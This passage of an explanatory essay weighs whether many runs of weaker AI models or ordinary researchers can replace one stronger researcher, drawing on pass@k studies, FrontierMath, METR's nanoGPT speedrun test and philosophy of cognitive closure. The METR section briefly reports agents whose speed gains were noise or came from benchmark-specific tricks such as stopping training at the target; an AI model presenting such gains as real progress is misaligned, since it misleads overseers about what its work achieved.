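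After July the project made little headway on the bound. Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, made the next big reduction. Working alone, he found a more flexible way of weighting the places where a pattern is likely to land on primes. Tao discovered the same method independently. Maynard's proof doesn't rely on Zhang's main theorem, so Zhang may have been only six months ahead of the next person to prove a finite bound, unless Zhang's success encouraged Maynard to finish sooner.

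Polymath then built on Maynard's method and lowered the bound from 600 to 246 in about five months. This is a clear case of many people improving one person's idea, but they weren't ordinary researchers. Tao already had a Fields Medal, and several other contributors were leading experts on prime numbers. The project shows that specialists can divide up the work of improving a proof, but it doesn't show how many mathematicians with ordinary records could have replaced them.

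More participants couldn't have used the same method to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Even if mathematicians assume a strong unproved conjecture about how evenly primes are spread, the method only proves a difference of at most 6. Methods of this kind have trouble distinguishing numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number, and a prime has exactly one, so getting to 2 requires another idea.

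## Many attempts by a weaker AI against one stronger AI

Researchers can give an AI model the same problem ten thousand times, with every attempt starting from the same state and no memory of earlier failures. They can then give a stronger model the same problem and tools, and compare what each model cost to run. Nobody can similarly rerun Yitang Zhang's career to see how often he would have found his proof about gaps between primes.

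The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for a crowd of independent researchers. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 10,000 attempts. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help.

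As with human researchers, failures alone can't show that *p*, the weaker model's chance of success per attempt, is zero, but they limit how large it can be. After 10,000 failures in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is 0.03 percent. If a stronger model solves the same problem half the time, its success rate per attempt is at least about 1,700 times the weaker model's.

*p* may never be exactly zero, because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time and picks each piece at random, with likelier pieces coming up more often. If every piece always has some chance, so does every possible text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Engineers often block the least likely pieces, which rules out some texts. But random typing also has some chance of producing the proof, so a nonzero *p* shows little about a model's ability. These experiments are therefore mainly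 useful for deciding between the speed and cost claims, because they can show how many attempts a weaker model needs and whether anyone could afford them.

### Small models with thousands of tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that weak models could solve many more problems when given repeated tries. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming-contest problems with one try each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On a set of real software faults, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9 percent with one try each and 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43 percent with one try each.

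Repetition could also be cheaper. Five tries per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the faults for about $11 in total, while one try with OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39. The speed claim predicts these results.

The eight Pythia models, however, solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 tries each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little computer code, so the models may have failed because they lacked knowledge. The best model size also depended on the type of problem. For the same amount of computation, a small Llama model solved more school mathematics problems than one almost nine times its size, but the larger model nearly always did better on the programming contest problems.

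In many of the tests, each tenfold increase in tries raised the share of problems solved by roughly the same amount. This would happen if problems differed enormously in difficulty. Suppose a tenth of them have a *p* of about 0.1, another tenth about 0.01, another tenth about 0.001, and so on. With each tenfold increase in tries, the AI would then solve roughly another tenth of the problems.

All these figures assume that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. Software tests can do this for code, but most mathematics problems have no such test. A small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9 percent of the mathematics problems with 100 tries per problem, and to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose one answer per problem without knowing which was right, either by majority vote or with another model that scored the answers. Over the same range of tries,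 the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent of problems correct.

Right answers can also be lucky guesses. The tiny Pythia-160M gave the correct final answer to 57 percent of the mathematics problems at least once in 10,000 tries. Many of these problems have small whole numbers as answers, so guessing probably explains much of that success.

### What reasoning training adds

Companies make models better at mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this training to test whether they can solve problems they couldn't solve before, or only solve the same ones more reliably.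 The table shows one of the paper's experiments, on 821 mathematics problems that the model had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate with one try per problem, but the original model solved more problems when both had 256 tries. The same reversal appeared in other families of models and in programming. On 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one group of programming problems, though, the trained model solved one that the original had missed.

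Lucky guesses don't explain the reversal. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. A better explanation is that training makes a model repeat its most successful approaches and abandon rare ones that would have solved a few unusual problems. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as varied as the original's, it still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many tries.

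Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than the original model at every number of tries. Practice alone had not produced this gain, which seems to have come from learning from a stronger model.

Other researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue that it does if training continues for long enough. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which cites *ProRL*, argues that it constrains models instead. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original.

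*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved one small model by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Average gains can't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' models also made large average gains. Stronger evidence would be a trained model that regularly solved problems its original version missed in thousands of tries.

### The edge of FrontierMath

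FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so guessing hardly ever works. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 of the problems. A single run solved 29 percent on average. The share solved at least once rose to 39 percent with four runs, 45 percent with sixteen and 46 percent with all thirty-two.

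If GPT-5 had a 29 percent chance of solving each problem in each run, it would have solved 99.998 percent of them in 32 runs. The actual share was far lower because GPT-5 solved some problems almost every time and others never. Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50 percent however many times it ran, but couldn't rule out that the share would keep growing very slowly forever.

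Different models tended to solve the same problems. Epoch AI had five other sets of runs, from various models and developers. Together the six sets solved 57 percent of FrontierMath, compared with the roughly 94 percent expected if each set's successes had been unrelated to the others'. ChatGPT Agent added the most, solving 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it alone could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that even endless runs of all these models would solve less than 70 percent.

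The researcher also picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more tries at each. It failed every time. Epoch AI points out that this doesn't prove the problems were impossible for GPT-5. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem once in 1,024 tries on average, and would have an 88 percent chance of failing 132 times in a row.

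The same arithmetic shows how the balance between quality and quantity could change with the length of a problem. A stronger model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves the ten-step problem about 360 times as often as the weaker one, a gap that a company could close by running more copies of the weaker model. On a fifty-step problem, the stronger model succeeds almost 6 trillion times as often, and closing that gap would take more copies than anyone could afford to run.

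Checking intermediate steps can remove this disadvantage. If a program could confirm each step before the model started the next, the weaker model would need about two tries per step, or about a hundred for the whole fifty-step problem. Long research projects fall somewhere between checking every step and checking none, because some intermediate results are easy to check, while errors in others can go unnoticed for months.

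Newer models soon passed Epoch AI's estimated limit. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had each scored about 87 percent on the same levels of FrontierMath, according to Digital Applied (2026). On Tier 4, the hardest level, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 problems and together solved eight, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Claude Fable 5 later scored about 88 percent on Tier 4.

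The problems changed between these tests, which weakens the evidence that one better model can beat any number of runs by weaker ones. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, and scores rose across the board. If the official answer is wrong, a model that finds the right one is marked wrong on every attempt, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 may only have had errors in the answer key. A fair comparison would run GPT-5 many times on the corrected set.

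OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That is a reason to be cautious about its own models' scores, but it doesn't explain the score of Anthropic's Claude.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised all of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

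Each model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This nearly eliminates false successes, but a model can fail because it can't translate a good argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. The table covers all of Astra's attempts.

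| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The goal is to find how small the largest number can be in such a set of a given size.

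Repetition clearly helped, since a single attempt could easily have missed three of the five solutions. But it raised the cost from roughly $20,000 for the original run, which solved two problems, to more than $220,000 for all the attempts, which together solved five. Astra's attempts were not all alike. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought its six solutions to problem 74 used three different arguments, and its four solutions to problem 126 also used three.

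The other four models' scores of zero are weak evidence of what they would achieve in a thousand attempts, because none of them got a second try. Running GPT-5.6 Sol a thousand times on problem 74, which Astra solved every time, would directly test whether many attempts by a weaker model can replace one attempt by a stronger one. This would cost at most $300,000, which isn't much more than Epoch AI spent on Astra.

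Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. At least five of them were among the 56 that Astra had failed to solve in 172 attempts. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. These solutions show that some AI system could solve the problems, but without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the success was due to a better model and how much to a bigger budget.

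### Agents on the nanoGPT speedrun

Most algorithmic insights make a system a few percent better, unlike a proof, which either works or doesn't. METR (2026) tested AI agents on a problem where progress is incremental, the nanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

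To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers, who thought they had spent 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8 percent of the training time. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other improvements and estimated that each 1 percent saved took about 16 hours, or $2,500.

This figure may be too low, because one volunteer also spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six improvements took on average.

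Six models then had up to $10,000 each, including their own running costs, for experiments to improve on a training record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000. The agents gained more for the same money at first, but people would have overtaken Opus 4.8 at about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 at about $2,300. If a 1 percent gain instead costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 stays ahead until about $14,400.

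For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before. For human volunteers, the cost of a 1 percent gain stayed about the same while they halved the training time from three minutes to one and a half. These results are close to the predictions of Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, in which running an agent twice doesn't give twice the gain.

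The agents' many attempts varied little. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which rearranged the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found.

Making many attempts also makes false progress more likely. Training times vary slightly between runs, so the fastest of 650 equally good programs will look faster than it is. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran the programs. Other gains were real but useless elsewhere, such as those from stopping training as soon as the model reached the target. The changes that the maintainer would have accepted made up only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

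METR had to discard some earlier runs, which started from a record set in November 2024, because the models could draw on improvements that volunteers had found later. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements." For the main test, METR checked that no model could name any record set after the starting point.

The results may understate what agents can do. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of most runs' cost. However, it doubts that a cheaper setup would have increased the largest gains. The Decoder notes that the test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

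METR also gave each model one long run, so it didn't test whether many runs of a weaker model could match one run of a stronger model. A hundred GPT-5 runs would cost up to a million dollars. If none found a real improvement, extra runs would look like a poor substitute for a better model on this problem. If one matched the 1.5 percent improvement that Opus 4.8 found for $10,000, Opus 4.8 would still be about a hundred times cheaper.

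## Ideas a mind cannot form, and whether a group can

Some philosophers think certain ideas are permanently out of reach for a mind, because it may lack the means to form a concept those ideas depend on. Repeated failures to reach an idea can't show that it is permanently out of reach.

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), gave this condition its usual name, cognitive closure. He defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its procedures for forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons still exist, so the limit is in the monkey's mind. A mind may also notice a problem without being able to form the solution. McGinn thinks people may be in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness, much as five-year-olds would be if they tried to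 understand relativity.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) notes that rats can't learn a maze based on prime numbers, however long they are trained, because they lack the concept. Whether something is a mystery depends on the creature. People can solve mazes that rats can't, but they need instruments to match the way ants and bees navigate by instinct.

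McGinn defines closure for a type of mind, which makes it hard to use for comparing human researchers. An ordinary physicist and a brilliant one presumably form concepts in the same way, so anything closed to one is closed to both. McGinn considers whether an "Einstein-like genius" might still explain consciousness, but suspects that the whole species faces the same obstacle. Closure would support the access claim better if the superior researcher were an AI system with a different kind of mind.

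### Five abilities

"Having" an idea can mean any of five things. Forming a concept is being able to think the thought at all. Finding an idea is arriving at it without being told. Understanding it is seeing why it is true and what else follows, checking it is establishing that it is correct, and using it is getting results from it. The cases in the table show that someone can lack any one of these and still have another. The example of the colour-blind man is from *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014).

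| What is missing | Who lacks it | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the concept | A colour-blind man who has never seen red | Sort red objects from others by asking his wife |
| Finding the idea | A physics student who could never have invented relativity | Understand it from lectures |
| Understanding it | A physicist baffled by particles that are in two places at once | Predict experiments accurately |
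| Checking it | A mathematician faced with a proof thousands of pages long | Use the theorem and trust colleagues for the proof |
| Using it | An AI researcher in 1986 who knew backpropagation but had no fast chips | Explain how it works |

Chomsky's rats show that finding a solution does not require understanding it. Suppose a maze has ten numbered junctions, and the way out is to turn right at the prime numbers (2, 3, 5 and 7) and left at the others. A rat that turns at random has one chance in 1,024 of getting through. Among 5,000 such rats, about five would succeed, and an experimenter could teach others the same route. If the experimenter then added junctions 11 to 20, a rat that understood prime numbers would get the new part right at once, but the trained rats would again have only one chance in 1,024.

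The difference matters for algorithmic insights, because anyone can test an algorithm by running it. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, reported small changes that improved the transformer. He couldn't explain why they worked and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". A laboratory that can't form some concept might therefore still find an algorithm that depends on it by chance. But it would have to find every such algorithm by trial, and finding one wouldn't help it predict the next.

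### The argument from other animals

The usual argument that humans are closed to something has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every other animal has ideas that it can't form.
2. Humans are animals, and evolved as the others did.
3. So there are ideas that humans can't form.

Chomsky considers it a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology that there are ideas human minds cannot form. The genes that enable people to grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and he sees no reason to think minds are different.

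Other animals seem to have clear limits on what they can think, and nobody in this debate doubts that humans evolved. The argument that humans must therefore have such limits too is weakest in assuming that no special human feature removes a limit all other animals share. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) draws a parallel with calculating machines. An adding machine can do only a few kinds of calculation, but the digital computer, which descends from such machines, can run any program given enough time and memory. An engineer in 1930 who assumed that the next machine would have the same limits as all earlier ones would have been wrong. Language or mathematics may have made a similar difference to humans, in which case the limits of other animals are a poor guide to ours.

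The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some truths must be unthinkable, without relying on the comparison with animals. He reasoned that anything that thinks must have some internal structure, since unstructured things such as bricks don't have beliefs, and that any structure restricts which beliefs its owner can have. This argument applies to every possible mind, so even a superhuman AI researcher would be unable to form some ideas, perhaps including some that ordinary people can.

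Vlerick replies that a limit on how a mind describes things needn't limit which things it can describe. One mind might locate a point on a map by two numbers. Another might choose a quarter of the map, then a quarter of that quarter, and so on, reaching an area about a millionth of the map after ten choices. Each mind may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can find the same point. Vlerick concludes that biological limits don't imply closure, but accepts that closure may still exist.

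The argument from animals, even if sound, doesn't identify any idea that humans can't form, and such ideas might have nothing to do with training an AI system. McGinn does name one, the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He argues that introspection reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and that studying the brain won't show us the connection either.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn's evidence mostly shows how baffling the problem of consciousness feels. People can have a true theory that baffles them. Quantum mechanics is a modern example. Chomsky gives the older example of Newton, who thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, though his theory of gravity still worked. McGinn may still be right about consciousness, but bafflement is weak evidence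 that people cannot find a theory.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects closure altogether. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he claims that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He disagrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch answers that if brains lack speed or memory, computers can provide it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

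He explains his reasoning in more detail in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A human brain is a universal computer, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. Any special equipment in another creature's brain is just more computing machinery, so a device attached to a human brain could do the same job. The only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both. All other differences between minds are in their software, which includes knowledge, habits and interests, and which can change.

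This would also rule out closure between one person and another. Patel asked whether the fifth or so of American adults who can't total a bank deposit slip could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could learn such things in principle, unless they had brain damage. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel objected that identical twins have very similar IQs even when they grow up in different families, which is hard to explain if ability depends on culture and choice. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat such twins alike because of some trait researchers haven't measured.

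That explanation seems strained, but the case against closure doesn't need it. Twins could inherit brains of similar speed and memory even if every human can form every concept that any other human can. Slower people might need ten thousand years to form some of those concepts. Deutsch's theory therefore contradicts the claim that some people can't reach certain ideas, but is compatible with the claim that some people take longer to reach them.

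Critics reply that no real brain is universal. One contributor to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* points out that a universal computer has unlimited memory and accepts any program, whereas people have limited memory and can't wipe and reload their brains. A notebook adds storage but doesn't increase how much a person can think about at once. Another contributor says that with an endless notebook he could probably work through an enormous calculation and still not understand the result. Time is an equally serious obstacle for anyone running a program by hand.

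Universal hardware also doesn't help anyone find the right program. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody altered it neuron by neuron. So apes already have suitable hardware, or nearly so, but no number of them will discover quantum theory, because they can't acquire the program by themselves. If humans lacked a program that some AI system had, their universal hardware wouldn't help them either. Deutsch therefore also has to claim that human software is universal, so that a mind able to invent and criticise explanations can keep doing so without limit.

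The best evidence for this further claim is how much people have already come to understand. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and might have reported that humans, having evolved among slow objects of moderate size, would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since then.

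A list of human discoveries can't include an idea that humans are unable to form. In reply to Deutsch, Chomsky argues that a search for explanations can be infinite and still have limits. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is in Greek. According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), he also regards convergence on the same ideas as a key sign that humans share an inborn capacity for science. If he is right, independent discoveries of the same idea may partly reflect how alike human minds are, and they aren't evidence about what ideas a different mind might have.

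### Whether a group shares its members' limits

Because the access claim has to hold for a whole field, closure would have to extend from individuals to groups. A short argument seems to show that it does:

1. A group has an idea only if at least one member has it.
2. No member can form this idea.
3. So the group can't have it.

The size of the group appears nowhere in the argument, so if it works for ten researchers it works for a billion.

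Taken literally, though, the premise is too strong, because groups that pooled their work could solve the two-stage puzzle even when no member could solve it alone. A more careful premise is that each concept the idea requires must be one that somebody in the group can form. This allows for pooled work, but a field would still be stuck if one of those concepts is beyond everyone in it.

Writing and notation give some reason to doubt even the careful version of the claim. Boudry and colleagues use the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, which mathematicians can describe precisely but probably can't picture. Counting its edges takes only a little notation. Two digits, each 0 or 1, are enough to give every corner of a square its own label, and three are enough for a cube. A tesseract needs four, so it has 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ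 in one digit, so four edges meet at each corner. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

Perhaps nobody has ever formed the concept of a tesseract if that means picturing one, but a schoolchild can reason about one correctly. Research mostly needs correct reasoning, so notation extends what people can discover. But somebody had to see that the pattern continues from three digits for a cube to four for a tesseract, and notation doesn't help a mind that can't use it, such as a rat's.

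Groups can also discover methods that depend on facts none of their members could state. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Peoples of the Amazon learned to make it safe by grating, washing and cooking it over several days, long before anyone had heard of cyanide. Generations of trial and imitation probably produced the method without anyone understanding all of it. This is a limited exception to the careful premise, because the same people could have learned the chemistry if someone had been able to teach them.

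### Proofs that no one has checked alone

Mathematics has clearer examples, because a proof has to be right at every step. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, which play much the same role as prime numbers do in arithmetic. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof that the list is complete runs to about 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by around a hundred mathematicians, and probably nobody has checked all of it.

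One expert reading five pages per working day could read 10,000 pages in about eight years. A single person is therefore limited by time and patience, and there is no sign of a concept that nobody can form. Whoever wrote each article presumably understood it. Together the mathematicians established something that none of them had established alone, but they used ideas that individuals could have.

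The proof of the classification of finite simple groups shows how a group of researchers can go wrong when every member relies on the others. Daniel Gorenstein, who had done much to organise the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. One part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, in more than a thousand pages.

The four-colour theorem concerns something much simpler, the colouring of flat maps. It states that four colours are always enough to keep neighbouring regions from matching. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that, whichever arrangement the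 map contained, a still smaller map would also need five colours, which is impossible because the map was already the smallest.

Many mathematicians disliked a proof that they couldn't check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. Mathematicians then had to trust a small, general program that other people can inspect, rather than a long special-purpose calculation.

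In Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem, the computer did far more checking than any person could have done, but people supplied the plan. Heinrich Heesch had already worked out much of the method, and each arrangement the computer checked is a drawing that a student can understand. The proof is strong evidence that nobody has to be able to check a whole proof unaided, but not that a group and its computer can form a concept that no member can.

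### What tools can add

Vlerick thinks that philosophers who argue for closure are wrong to judge human knowledge by what the brain can do without tools. Tools can increase how much people can process, and he adds that they can also change how people reason. For example, Immanuel Kant believed that humans could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other, but Einstein used mathematics and earlier physicists' work to conceive of them differently.

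Boudry and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent to show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would help. Nobody can show either this or that some combination will always be enough, because nobody knows what tools people will have in a thousand years. So assigning the burden of proof to one side doesn't settle the matter.

They also doubt that science will ever hit a wall. If there is a limit, they expect it to feel like a swamp, where each further step takes more effort but none is impossible. That kind of limit fits the claim that some ideas take more effort to reach, rather than the claim that some ideas cannot be reached at all.

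The appeal to tools is less convincing when the tool is itself a capable researcher. A pencil contributes no ideas, and Appel and Haken's computer carried out a plan that people had made. If an AI system proposes the missing concept, people equipped with that system have reached it, but only because their group now includes the better researcher. If that counts, every idea a machine can explain to us is within our reach, and the access claim is false by definition. A fair test would let the ordinary group use computers for storage, calculation and checking, but not the system whose superiority is in question.

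### The sealed envelope

Suppose an exceptionally able researcher solves a problem and keeps the solution secret. A billion ordinary researchers, who never tire or die, then work on the same problem. The solution consists of 100 choices between two options, and they can't tell when they are getting closer. If each of them tries one combination per second and they never repeat a combination, trying them all will take about 40 trillion years. Anyone who watched for the first billion years would almost certainly see only failure, just as if the researchers were incapable of having the idea.

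Opening the envelope would show which explanation is right. If the researchers read the solution, see why it works and can then solve related problems that it doesn't mention, they could form the concept all along and had only failed to find the idea. If they can follow each step but still have to guess at every new problem, like rats that have learned the first ten junctions, they probably would never have gained the concept by searching longer, even if they had eventually hit on the right combination by luck.

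One lesson might not be enough, since a five-year-old who fails to understand relativity may understand it well at 25. The experimenters should therefore keep doubling the teaching time and try new notations and explanations. If performance on new problems improves a little with each doubling, the limit seems to slow learning rather than prevent it. If performance never rises above guessing, a permanent limit becomes increasingly likely, though no finite amount of teaching could prove it.

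When a researcher publishes a great discovery, we can see whether others are able to understand and build on it. Einstein may have been decades ahead of everyone else with general relativity, but physics students now learn it routinely and solve problems he never considered. They can form his concepts, even if they would never have found them. This evidence is biased, because a discovery that nobody else could follow might never win recognition. Still, it suggests that the best human researchers differ from the rest mainly in what they can find, which fits the cost claim better than the access claim. People could run the same test on an AI system's discovery by studying its proof or algorithm and then trying to produce the next one without its help.

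## Research taste and the limited supply of experiments

The best human researchers seem to differ from the rest mainly in what they can discover, and discoveries in AI research usually require experiments. A researcher who thinks of a new training method can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether it works. She has to compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. Training both models takes chips, and her laboratory has a limited number. If they are all in use, a thousand more colleagues with ideas of their own would add to the queue of experiments without speeding it up.

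In a note to its essay on superstar pay, Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two of the ten, and a superstar gets insights from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two. The calculation is simple:

insights = experiments run × share that yield an insight

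Adding researchers increases the number of experiments only until there are enough people to keep all the chips in use. The share of experiments that yield an insight depends on research taste, not headcount. If each batch of ten takes a month, the very good researchers get 24 insights a year whether there are five of them or five thousand, and the superstar gets 36. A company choosing between a thousand competent copies and four better researchers should choose the four, provided they can set up ten experiments a month.

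The very good researchers can still catch up if they have 18 months instead of 12, or 50% more chips. More time or chips can make up for their lower quality, though more people can't, so the example supports the speed claim. It would support the access claim only if the superstar's third insight came from an experiment that the others would never try, even with a hundred times as many chips.

Epoch AI's example also assumes that all the very good researchers learn the same things. If a thousand of them each proposed ten different experiments, the best ten of the 10,000 might all yield insights, but the laboratory lacks the skill to pick them out. Mathematicians can check a colleague's proof on paper, but an AI laboratory often can't check a proposal without using the computing power it hoped to save.

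### Getting more from the same chips

Extra researchers can still help by making each experiment use less compute or provide more information. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) consider a company whose AI systems make coding about 100 times faster while people still choose the experiments. They guess that software would improve about 5 times as fast, mostly because the company would use its chips better. It could temporarily assign all its chips to its most promising project, because that team would have its next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one finished. AI coders could also look for bugs before each experiment and stop it once the outcome was clear.

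Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a more extreme case, in which 30 digital copies replace each employee. The copies have the same skills as the employee but think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power for experiments and training grows no faster than before. The table shows what the five researchers expected.

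| Researcher | Progress as a whole | Speedup | Effect of better experiment design on the time experiments take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times | 15% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times | Less than removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times | 2 to 4 times faster |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 2 to 5 times faster |
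| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times | 10 to 15% faster |

Most of them blamed the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. The geometric mean of their speedups is about 5, which is small for 900 times as much thinking. About half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland double this figure to about 10 to get the effect on software alone. In Charles Jones's equation, a tenfold speedup from 900 times the effort implies a parallel exponent of about 0.34, close to the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for extra copies.

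Five people are too few to establish an exponent. The interviewers found them through their own contacts, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The five also disagreed widely about experiment design, the part of the scenario closest to taste. One argued that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest.

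Taste is much more valuable if the second view is right. Suppose a laboratory can run ten of a hundred possible experiments, and one is worth 100 units while the others are worth 1 unit each. Picking ten at random gains about 20 units on average, while a researcher who always includes the best one gains 109. If the hundred experiments are all worth between 1 and 2 units, even perfect choices gain less than twice as much as random ones do on average.

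A company with abundant labour could also replace a few large experiments with many small ones, since coding usually takes most of the time in small experiments. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve their smaller predecessors, GPT-1 and GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on those would have dropped a very useful method. Extra researchers would help more with writing prompts and with fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, because both need few chips.

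### Number, speed and quality

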